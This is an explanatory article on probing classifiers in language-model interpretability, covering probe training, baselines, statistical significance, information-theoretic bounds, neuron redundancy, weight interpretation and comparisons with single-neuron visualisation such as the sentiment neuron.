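# What a Successful Probe Shows About Groups of Neurons and Linguistic Properties

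## What is a probe, and when does it count as successful?

A probe, also called a probing classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a linguistic property from a language model's activations. Linguistic properties are labels that linguists assign to words or sentences, such as plural, past tense or verb. Language models learn from text without these labels, usually by predicting the next word. Researchers commonly use probes to test whether they can still recover the labels from the model.

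The model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every word. The whole list is a representation, a neuron is one position in it, and an activation is the value at that position for a given word in a given sentence. Studies take the list from different components of the model.

When a probe predicts well on new examples, researchers often conclude that a group of neurons encodes the property. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what "predicts well" means, and an accuracy figure alone is not enough to establish that.

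### Origins

Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues. Both trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, the presence of a given word, and the order of two words from an embedding of the whole sentence. Until then, researchers had mostly compared sentence representations by using them in applications such as sentiment classification, where a good score reveals little about what information the representations contain.

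The word "probe" comes from work on images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network. They compared the classifiers to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. In the network ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 94% near the input to 31% near the output. A later layer cannot hold information about the image that the earlier layers lacked, so they explain the drop by saying that the network gradually rearranges the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A probe therefore measures how well the classifier can use the information in a layer, rather than the total amount of information there.

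In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used classifiers to test hypotheses about how a network computes its answers. They trained networks to solve spelled-out sums such as "ten minus (five plus three)", wrote down two procedures a network might follow, and worked out what each would require it to keep in memory at every step. They then tested those predictions by training classifiers on the network's internal states, and the results fitted the procedure that keeps a running total. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) standardised the method for sentences with ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences, 10,000 test sentences and equally frequent classes.

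All of these studies probed whole representations. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) used the probe's weights to rank the neurons within a representation by importance. The models they studied are old, but they explain the method in unusual detail.

Researchers still use probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists probing classifiers among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies a linear probe to 25 language models to test whether they separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses linear probes to recover a sentence's subject, verb and object, in one case using only a large model's representation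 of the final full stop.

### The procedure

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) and *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describe essentially the same steps.

1. Researchers take a trained model and freeze it, so that nothing they do afterwards changes its internal settings.
2. They run sentences through the model and record the activations for each word.
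3. They attach a label to each recorded list of activations, for example "noun" or "verb".
4. They train a classifier to predict the label from the activations. The classifier sees neither the word nor the sentence.
5. They test the classifier on held-out examples, which took no part in its training.

Dalvi and colleagues did this with a translation model and a language model. Both were LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and were common before transformers. The translation model had two layers of 500 neurons in each reading direction, which gives 2,000 activations per word. For most tasks, the researchers trained the probes on 20,000 sentences and tested them on 4,000 new ones. Automatic taggers supplied the part-of-speech labels, so the accuracy of the part-of-speech probes measures how often they agree with a tagger.

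The fifth step guards against overfitting. A classifier with thousands of adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in its training examples, and Alain and Bengio warn that the results of such a probe would be meaningless.

Studies differ in how new their test examples are. In an ordinary split by sentence, the test sentences are new, but many of their words have already appeared in training. Conneau and colleagues used a stricter split for tense and number, in which no word form was a target (a verb for tense, a noun for number) in both training and testing, so the probe could not succeed by remembering which form went with which label.

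### The classifier

The usual probe for a property with several possible labels is logistic regression. For each label the probe has one weight per neuron. It multiplies every activation by its weight and adds up the products, which gives the label a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P_\theta(l \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

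Here $z_i$ is the list of activations for word $x_i$, $\theta_l$ is the list of weights for label $l$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all labels. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Many versions also add a separate constant to each label's score, so that common labels can start with a higher score than rare ones.

For example, suppose a probe uses two neurons, whose activations for some word are 2 and −1. If the weights for "plural" are 1.5 and 0.5, the plural score is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5. If the weights for "singular" are −0.5 and 0.5, the singular score is −0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.5. The plural score is higher by 4, which the formula converts to a probability of about 98% for "plural".

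Training searches for the weights that minimize the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label, summed over all training words. In the toy case, the word adds about 0.02 if it is plural and about 4.02 if it is singular, so confident mistakes add by far the most to the total.

Dalvi and colleagues add two penalties to this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2$$

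The L1 penalty, $\|\theta\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty, $\|\theta\|_2^2$, is the sum of their squares. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly each one counts. Both penalties discourage large weights. L1 pushes equally hard on a weight however small it gets, so it drives unhelpful weights to zero and leaves few neurons in use. L2 pushes less as a weight shrinks, and it favors weight that is spread across neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and their weights must sum to 2. The L1 penalty is 2 whether the weights are 2 and 0 or 1 and 1, while the L2 penalty is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

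Mild penalties reduce accuracy only slightly. For English part of speech, Dalvi and colleagues measured 94.0% accuracy without penalties and 93.4% with both penalties set to 0.00001, the value they adopted. With either penalty set to 1, accuracy fell to 14.3%.

They chose a linear probe because its weights can be inspected, and because earlier work had found similar trends with more complex classifiers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites newer evidence that supports this choice, at least for word structure. In a comparison on the multilingual models mT5 and ByT5, linear classifiers did as well as small nonlinear networks.

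### Accuracy against a baseline

Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8% and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what the score is compared with. Conneau and colleagues' results for tense show how much the choice of comparison matters. Their task is to tell whether the main verb of a sentence is in the present or the past. Always guessing the same tense scores 50.0%, and a classifier given only the sentence's length scores 56.5%. A classifier given only the words in the sentence scores 77.7%, because other verbs in a sentence tend to share the main verb's tense. A probe that scores 75% would therefore beat chance by 25 points but still do worse than the word-based classifier, which uses no neural network.

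One author checked 200 of the test sentences by hand and found that the automatic tense labels were right in 85% of them, so some of a probe's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

A weak baseline can make a result look more surprising than it is. Adi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the words in a sentence, which discards word order, and found that a classifier could still identify which of two words came first 70% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. They point out that some words tend to precede others in English. A fairer baseline would be a classifier given only the two words.

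Other studies train the same probe on a randomised copy of the network. This can be a demanding comparison, because even random layers often pass on much usable information about the input.

For word-level properties, Dalvi and colleagues chose a baseline that is hard to beat. It gives each word its most frequent label, and gives unknown words the most frequent label overall. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so this baseline is right more than 90% of the time.

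| Task | Most frequent label per word | Probe on translation model | Probe on language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 91.6% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| English semantic tags | 84.2% | 90.1% | 86.0% |
| German part of speech | 89.3% | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| German morphology | 83.7% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| French part of speech | 92.8% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| French morphology | 89.5% | 88.0% | 90.1% |

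The 93.5% for English part of speech is thus 1.9 points higher than a lookup table's score. On semantic tags, which label a word's kind of meaning, the score is lower but the gain is larger, at 5.9 points. The probe on the translation model makes about 23% fewer errors than the lookup table on part of speech and about 37% fewer on semantic tags.

Dalvi and colleagues write that the probes beat the baseline everywhere except on French part of speech in the language model. Their results show a second exception, French morphology in the translation model, where the probe is 1.5 points below the baseline.

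A probe that loses to this baseline gives no evidence of anything beyond what a list of words and their usual labels would supply. The activations can still contain the information, since a probe that labels 88% of French words correctly is plainly getting something from them. A report of success therefore needs to say whether the probe only did better than chance or also did better than choosing each word's usual label.

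### Real margins and lucky ones

A test set is a sample, and a probe can do well on it by luck. If $p$ is the true accuracy and $n$ the number of independent test items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On 1,000 independent items, half singular and half plural, a probe that guesses has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. It will usually score between roughly 47% and 53%, so a score of 52% is not evidence that a probe does better than guessing. A score of 56% is nearly four standard errors above chance and very unlikely to be luck.

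Words from the same sentence are not independent, and Dalvi and colleagues give the size of their test sets in sentences and report no standard errors. A deliberately pessimistic calculation counts each of the 4,000 sentences as a single item, which gives the difference between probe and baseline a standard error of about 0.6 points. The gain of 1.9 points on English part of speech is about three times that and looks real. The gain of 0.4 points on French part of speech is smaller than one standard error, so it is indistinguishable from zero by this calculation.

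Because the probe and baseline label the same words, anyone with their individual predictions can run a more sensitive test. Only words that exactly one of them labels correctly contribute to the difference in accuracy. If, out of 1,000 independent words, only the probe is right on 60 and only the baseline is right on 40, the probe's accuracy is 2 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 1 point.

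None of this accounts for other sources of luck. A different division into training and test data may give a different margin, and Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment across data splits and random seeds. They also advise reporting the trend across layers as well as the peak, because the highest of many scores can be above chance by luck. If 24 layers held no information and their scores varied independently, the best would typically still score about 3 percentage points above chance on a balanced test of 1,000 items.

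### From accuracy to encoding

Researchers have drawn a range of conclusions from probes that pass on all these counts. Conneau and colleagues take success on the tense task to mean that the network stores readable information about tense. Adi and colleagues also draw conclusions from failure. If they cannot train a classifier to predict a property, they conclude that the representation does not encode it, or at least not in a useful way. Hupkes and colleagues treat good predictions as evidence of how the network works. Belinkov observes that researchers in this field often use terms such as quality, readability and usability without defining them precisely.

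The claim at issue is that if a probe generalises, a group of neurons encodes the property it predicts. A probe generalises if it predicts the property better than a stated baseline on examples outside its training data, by more than sampling error would explain. The claim concerns a group because the probe adds up contributions from many neurons. "Encodes" is less precise, but in its weakest sense it means that the property is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations. Many readers will take the word to mean more, for instance that particular neurons are dedicated to the property, or that the model relies on them when it produces text.

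## Why does a probe that generalises show that some group of neurons carries the information?

A group of neurons carries information about a linguistic property if its activations are statistically dependent on the property's labels. For grammatical number, this means that plural words are more common at some activation values than at others. A group can be a single neuron or a whole layer. A probe that generalises shows that at least one group carries this information, by the following argument.

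1. To label a new word, the probe uses only the word's activations and the weights fixed in training.
2. If activations and labels were independent, no rule based on the activations could, on average, be right more often than always giving the most frequent label.
3. The probe is right more often than that on new examples, by more than luck would explain. The activations and labels are therefore dependent.
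4. A neuron with zero weight has no effect on the probe's output. The neurons with non-zero weights therefore jointly carry the information.

For example, suppose 60% of nouns are singular and the activations are independent of grammatical number. A probe that predicts "singular" for a share $q$ of the nouns is right on $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$ of them. This is at most 60%, which the probe reaches by predicting "singular" every time. The same limit applies to more complex probes.

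The argument does not work for training examples, because a probe can fit chance patterns in them. Accuracy on new examples also has to be compared with the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent value. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) report slightly over 65% accuracy for Latin, averaged over several grammatical attributes. That baseline also averages 65%, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the activations carry the information.

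The way researchers train the probe determines how far the zero weights narrow down the group. Without an L1 penalty, almost no weight ends up at exactly zero, so the group is usually the whole representation, and the result shows only that the information is somewhere in it. To make a claim about a smaller group, researchers need a penalty that removes neurons or a probe that receives only that group's activations.

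A probe's failure does not show that the neurons lack the information because, as Barez and colleagues note, low accuracy may also mean that the probe is too simple to extract it. Suppose two independent neurons are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a noun is plural exactly when they match. Neither neuron is correlated with the label, so training a logistic-regression probe on many examples drives both weights towards zero, and its predicted probability that any noun is plural stays near 50%. A probe that multiplied the two activations would classify every noun correctly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a real case in which a nonlinear probe recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

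### A lower bound on the information

The probe's loss on new examples also gives a minimum for the amount of information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

Here $Y$ is the label and $Z$ is the list of activations. The entropy $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations, and is 1 bit when the label has two equally common values. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations and the true probability of each label given those activations.

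Nobody knows those true probabilities, but the probe supplies estimates of them. Its expected cross-entropy on new examples is

$$H_q(Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. It is never negative. The cross-entropy can therefore be higher than the true remaining uncertainty but never lower, which gives the bound:

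$$I(Y;Z) \geq H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid Z)$$

Suppose singular and plural are equally common and the probe's expected loss on new examples is 0.3 bits. Then the activations carry at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits of information about grammatical number, out of a possible 1 bit.

Researchers estimate the loss by dividing the probe's total cross-entropy on the test set by the number of test examples. Software often uses natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 then converts the result to bits. The estimate has sampling error, so a small test set can make the bound look higher or lower than it is. The bound also does not measure how much the model's processing contributed, since the input sentence already contains the information.

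A better probe has a lower cross-entropy, which gives a higher bound, closer to the true amount of information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best-performing probe available, even if it is complex.

A low bound can also come from a probe that is too confident. Suppose a probe is right on 90% of a balanced test set but always gives its chosen label a probability of 99.9%. Its mistakes raise its average loss to about 0.998 bits, so the bound is close to zero. But by Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, 90% accuracy on a balanced two-way label requires at least 0.53 bits of information.

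The same bound applies to part of a representation. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) uses it for chosen subsets of neurons and divides the result by the entropy of the label to get a percentage. This measure is harder to misread than accuracy when one label is much more common than the others. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that the measure was roughly zero in the Latin case, where 65% accuracy looked respectable.

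### Example: information spread over many neurons

The following constructed example shows how weak signals add up. Let the label $y$ be +1 for plural and −1 for singular, with both equally common. Each of 100 neurons has the activation

$$x_i = 0.2y + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, independent from neuron to neuron. The best linear probe gives all the neurons it uses the same weight and answers "plural" when their sum is positive.

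When the probe adds up $k$ neurons, the signal grows to $0.2k$, but the noise grows only to $\sqrt{k}$, because independent errors partly cancel. The accuracy is therefore $\Phi(0.2\sqrt{k})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column below shows the accuracy if the noise in any two neurons has a correlation of 0.1 instead.

| Neurons in the probe | Accuracy with independent noise | Accuracy with correlated noise |
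|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| 25 | 84.1% | 70.6% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 72.8% |

With independent noise, a probe on all 100 neurons is nearly always right, although no single neuron does much better than chance. With correlated noise, the neurons share part of their error, so adding more soon stops helping, and even an unlimited number would give only 73.6% accuracy. A group can therefore carry much more usable information than any one of its neurons, but only if the neurons' errors differ.

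The example also separates several claims that people often confuse when they say that "these neurons" encode a property. A group is sufficient for a given accuracy if a probe of the stated kind reaches that accuracy from the group alone. It is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. A neuron is necessary if no probe of that kind can reach the accuracy without it.

With independent noise, any 25 of the 100 neurons are sufficient for 84.1% accuracy. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ such groups, so a researcher who finds one has not found the only one. Each group is minimal, since 24 neurons give only 83.6%. No single neuron is necessary, because any 25 of the other 99 are sufficient. All 100 neurons are also sufficient, but far from minimal.

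In general, adding neurons to a group never reduces the information it carries, since a probe can ignore the extra neurons. The measured accuracy can still fall, because a probe with more weights overfits more easily. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues allow for this by assigning each group the best accuracy of any of its subsets.

### Redundancy in real models

Several experiments have found that different groups of neurons can support the same prediction. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe to separate ordinary sentences from versions with randomly inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They concatenated the activations from all of a model's layers at the end of each sentence and used an L1 penalty to select a very small fraction of the neurons. They then trained a new probe on only those neurons, using an L2 penalty.

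For comparison, they trained probes on random groups of the same size, drawn 30 times. On a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, the random groups also gave useful predictions, but the selected groups did better, especially at the smallest sizes. The selected neurons were therefore more informative than average, though other neurons also carried plenty of information.

*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) tested substitution more systematically, in Llama2-7B. It ranked the 352,256 neurons in the model's feed-forward layers by how well they indicate a language skill, then divided the ranking into 5,504 sets of 64. Across six tasks, probe accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked sets beat a random baseline. A probe's success on the highest-ranked set would therefore not show that only that set carries the information.

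Neurons can also substitute for one another in a model's own behaviour, which researchers test with interventions. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six neurons linked to the word "an" before a vowel. The experiment switched off nearly all other feed-forward neurons in the six layers containing them and tested all 64 on/off combinations of the six. The neurons contributed unequally but were partly interchangeable, and others in the group could replace even the one that was strongest by itself.

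*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes redundancy as a well-known property of neural networks that is useful because it makes behaviour degrade gradually when a few neurons are damaged. The paper calls a representation distributed when each feature involves many neurons and each neuron responds to several features.

A successful probe on a whole layer does not show that the information is spread across many neurons. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, one of which is always +1 for plural and −1 for singular, while the other 99 contain only noise. A well-trained probe on all 100 would be almost perfect, and its accuracy alone would not distinguish this layer from one in which every neuron contributed a little. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore separate extrinsic probing, which tests whether a property can be predicted from a representation,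 from intrinsic probing, which also tests whether the information is spread out or concentrated in a few neurons.

### Example: information that needs two neurons

In a second constructed example, a neuron is useful to the probe even though it is uninformative by itself. The label $y$ is again +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two neurons:

$$a = y + n, \qquad b = n$$

The term $n$ is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3, independent of the label. It could represent some other quantity that affects both neurons, such as how common the word is.

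A probe on $a$ alone is right 63% of the time, because the noise is usually larger than the signal. A probe on $b$ alone is right 50% of the time, since $b$ has no relation to the label. A probe on both, with weights of 1 and −1, computes $a - b = y$ and is always right.

Alone, $a$ carries about 0.08 bits of information and $b$ carries none, while the pair carries the full 1 bit. Testing neurons one at a time and adding up the results would miss most of this information. Perfect accuracy requires both neurons, and the pair is also minimal.

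*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) uses the term "suppressor" for a variable like $b$, which is uninformative by itself but statistically related to an informative one. The paper's example is a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need a patient's age to use the blood pressure reading correctly.

### What a large weight means

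The two neurons in the second example have weights of equal size, but only $a$ is related to the label. A large weight therefore does not show that a neuron is informative on its own.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used the same construction to warn brain researchers about this mistake. In their version, one channel picks up a brain signal mixed with a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the distractor. They conclude that non-zero weights on both channels show only that the signal is present in at least one of them.

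In another of their examples, the two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and identical means in the second, so the second channel is uninformative by itself. But the noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This raises accuracy from about 93% with the first channel alone to about 99%, calculated from their figures. The large weight is correct for prediction, but it doesn't measure how informative the second channel is by itself.

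Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they describe how to extract the signal. They contrast this with a pattern, which describes how strongly the extracted signal appears in each channel. For a probe with a single score $s$, the pattern is, up to a constant factor, the covariance of each neuron's activation with that score:

$$\text{pattern}_j \propto \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, s)$$

In the two-neuron example, the score is $a - b = y$. Its covariance is 1 with $a$ and 0 with $b$, so the pattern correctly shows that only $a$ varies with the label.

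They also compared filters and patterns in a simulation with 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. They trained logistic-regression classifiers on 100 datasets and correlated the weights with the true pattern. The average correlation was 0.44 for weights trained without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. After they converted the weights to patterns, the average correlation rose to between 0.96 and 0.99.

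The penalties reduced the problem but did not remove it. All the classifiers consistently put large weights on a corner of the simulated grid that had no signal, across the datasets. Finding the same large weights in repeated experiments is therefore not enough to show that the neurons are informative.

A pattern also depends on the quality of the probe, because noise left in the probe's score shows up in the pattern. For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each neuron and the label, which a researcher could calculate one neuron at a time without training a probe. The pattern also gives $b$ a value of zero, although the probe needs $b$ to be accurate. Patterns are suited to finding where a property appears, but researchers need the weights to see how a particular probe extracts it.

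Recent work on language models applies the same distinction. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would let it answer correctly without that reasoning. To change the model's behaviour, they used the average states of the two classes instead of the probe's weights, because the weights also cancel noise. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise treats a linear probe as a filter and the difference between class averages as a pattern.

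Probe weights also tend to vary more between samples than differences between class averages do. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions from two halves of the same data using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two directions are identical. For English in one model, the agreement was 0.86 for differences between class averages and 0.52 for probe weights. In a larger model, the figures were 0.88 and 0.68. The researchers did not choose the layers for probe stability, which may have put the probes at a disadvantage. The instability may come from noise cancellation or from redundancy, which lets different weights give almost the same predictions.

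### What a small weight means

A neuron can also have a small or zero weight and still be informative. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation, a probe can give all the weight to one of them, though both carry the same information.

If two neurons have identical activations, the L1 penalty is the same whether the probe splits the weight between them or puts it all on one. The training algorithm then determines the split, and may give one neuron a weight of zero. Real neurons are more often near-duplicates. In that case, a probe with an L1 penalty tends to put more weight on whichever neuron fits the training sample slightly better, and another sample can reverse the choice. In both cases, a neuron with zero weight may carry as much information as the one the probe uses.

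An L2 penalty favours splitting weight equally between neurons with identical activations. The combination of L1 and L2 penalties that Dalvi and colleagues used does too, because the L1 part is the same however the weight is divided, while the L2 part is smallest when the division is equal.

Splitting the weight creates a different problem for anyone who ranks neurons by weight. If ten duplicate neurons share a total weight of 2 equally, each has a weight of 0.2, so a separate neuron with a weight of 0.5 ranks above all ten. But if the activations vary by similar amounts, the ten duplicates together have four times as much influence on the score as that neuron.

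The L1 and L2 penalties also favour neurons with large activations. If a neuron's activations were ten times larger, a weight one tenth the size would give the same predictions, with a tenth of the L1 penalty and a hundredth of the L2 penalty. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling every neuron's activations to the same variance before training the probe.

Duplicates also affect tests that remove neurons from a probe. If an L1 probe has put all the weight on one of two duplicates, deleting that neuron without retraining leaves the probe without the information. Retraining the probe on the remaining neurons restores its accuracy, because it can use the other duplicate. Only the test with retraining checks whether the neuron was necessary for decoding the property.

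For these reasons, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues expect that choosing neurons by how well a probe predicts from them on held-out data is more reliable than choosing them by the size of the probe's weights. Brain researchers do something similar when they train a separate classifier on each small region of the brain. Haufe and colleagues explain that the accuracy of such a classifier shows that the information is somewhere in the region, but its weights do not reliably show where.

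## How does this differ from looking at what single neurons respond to?

Neuron visualisation is another way to connect neurons with linguistic properties. A researcher chooses one neuron, looks at the text on which its activation is highest or lowest, and describes what those examples have in common. Unlike probing, this requires no labels or classifier. It is also older than probing. Belinkov and Glass cite work from 1991 in which Elman compared activations in a small network with grammatical relations such as agreement.

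### How neuron visualisation works

1. Researchers choose a neuron in a trained model.
2. They run text through the model and record the neuron's activation at every word or character.
3. They either colour the text according to the activation or sort the examples and list the strongest ones.
4. They look for something that the strongest examples share and others lack, and name the neuron after it.

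Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, applied this to LSTMs that read text one character at a time and predict the next character. They trained some models on *War and Peace* and others on the source code of the Linux kernel. They then coloured the text by the value of a single memory cell (a neuron in the sense used here), from red for −1 to blue for +1.

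Several cells had a clear pattern. Some turned on inside quotation marks, code comments, or the brackets after the word "if". Another had higher values in more deeply indented code. One cell's value started high on each line and slowly fell until the next line break, so it worked as a counter of line length.

The cell for quotation marks stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although the training procedure could not directly detect dependencies longer than 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. They call the cells reliable but report no accuracy, so readers have to judge from the coloured examples.

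*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has a more recent example from a transformer in which most weights are zero. On a collection of simple stories, one neuron's activation averages −2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Its highest values, between 3.5 and 3.9, occur on verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". Its lowest values, between −7.2 and −6.4, occur mostly on "is" and "are". Someone who listed only the highest values would call this a speech-verb neuron and miss the lowest values, which are almost as far from the average.

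The result also depends on where the researchers record the activation. These values come from just before the layer applies a function called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. It turns −2 into about −0.05 and −7 into almost 0. After GELU, the neuron's values for "is" and for an average word are nearly the same, while its values for the speech verbs still stand out.

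### Comparison with probing

Probing starts from a chosen concept and looks for neurons related to it, whereas visualisation looks for a concept that a given neuron responds to. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) compares the two methods on several other points.

| | Visualisation | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A neuron | A concept |
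| Produces | A description of what the neuron responds to | A ranking of neurons for the concept |
| Scope | Particular examples | A whole dataset |
| Labelled data | Not needed | Needed |
| Human judgement | Needed for each neuron | Not needed to rank neurons |
| Number of neurons it can cover | Small | Large |
| Tests the effect on the model's predictions | No | No |

The table describes visualisation in the narrow sense of colouring individual texts. Sajjad and colleagues classify lists of strongest examples separately, because such lists summarise a neuron's behaviour over a whole collection of text. In a 2017 study they cite, Kádár and colleagues extracted the 20 strongest five-word contexts for each neuron and named the concepts by hand. This method covers more text than colouring does, but a person still has to interpret every list.

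Sajjad and colleagues list five limitations of visualisation. It is subjective, covering a whole network takes too much human effort, and it works poorly for neurons that respond to different things in different contexts. It does not identify groups of neurons that represent a concept together. Some neurons also have no pattern that a person can see.

A person who spent one minute on each of the 352,256 feed-forward neurons in Llama2-7B would need almost 5,900 hours. Researchers therefore shortlist neurons, for example by choosing those whose activations vary most, but a shortlist can leave out neurons that matter for the property being studied.

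The problem with groups is more basic, because looking at more neurons one at a time does not solve it. In the earlier example with neurons $a$ and $b$, colouring a text by $b$ would show no pattern related to grammatical number, even though a probe needs $b$ to predict number perfectly. Lists of strongest examples have the same weakness, since they also treat each neuron separately.

Language models can now do much of the work that people used to do. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), one model receives a description and writes 40 sentences that should strongly activate the component described and 40 unrelated ones. In another test, a model sees a sentence with the most strongly activating word marked and chooses the best-fitting of five descriptions, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Tests like these give a score rather than a general impression,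 so researchers can compare descriptions across many neurons. The score still depends on the judgement of the model that wrote the sentences or chose the description.

Probing is limited in a different way, because it can find only properties that someone has labelled. Few researchers would have thought to label every character with its distance from the last line break, but Karpathy and colleagues could see the line-length cell in the coloured text. Visualisation can therefore suggest properties to test with a probe. Researchers can also use it to check what a neuron responds to after a probe has selected it.

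### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, used both methods. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 neurons on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte (in English, roughly the next character). They then trained logistic-regression classifiers on the model's state at the end of each review to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Sentiment is a property of meaning rather than grammar, but a probe for tense or number works the same way.

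Radford and colleagues inspected the weights of their L1-penalized classifiers and found that one neuron stood out. Its activations on IMDB film reviews formed two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. A threshold on this neuron classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons.

Radford and colleagues then coloured six reviews by the neuron's value at each character. The value followed the sentiment of the passage the model was reading, so it could change several times within a review. They had drawn the six at random from 100 high-contrast reviews, so the pictures probably show the neuron at its clearest. They also fixed the neuron's value while the model generated text, which changed the sentiment of the reviews. This evidence comes from an intervention rather than from a probe or a picture.

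Because the other 4,095 neurons added only 0.58 percentage points, Radford and colleagues suggested that the sentiment neuron alone represented almost all the sentiment information the model retained. This does not follow, because the other neurons could carry the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by retraining the classifier without the sentiment neuron, using the original model and four datasets.

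| Dataset | All neurons | Without the sentiment neuron | Only the sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film-review sentences) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the neuron reduced accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, so the other neurons carry enough information to replace it almost completely. IMDB was also an unusually favourable dataset for the original claim. The neuron alone was 0.8 points less accurate than the full set of neurons on IMDB, but at least 3 points less accurate on each of the other three datasets.

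Donnelly and Roegiest also conclude that the neuron can make a classifier worse, because accuracy on the Stanford dataset rose by 0.11 points without it. This is weak evidence, since 0.11 points would be two sentences on that dataset's standard test set of 1,821.

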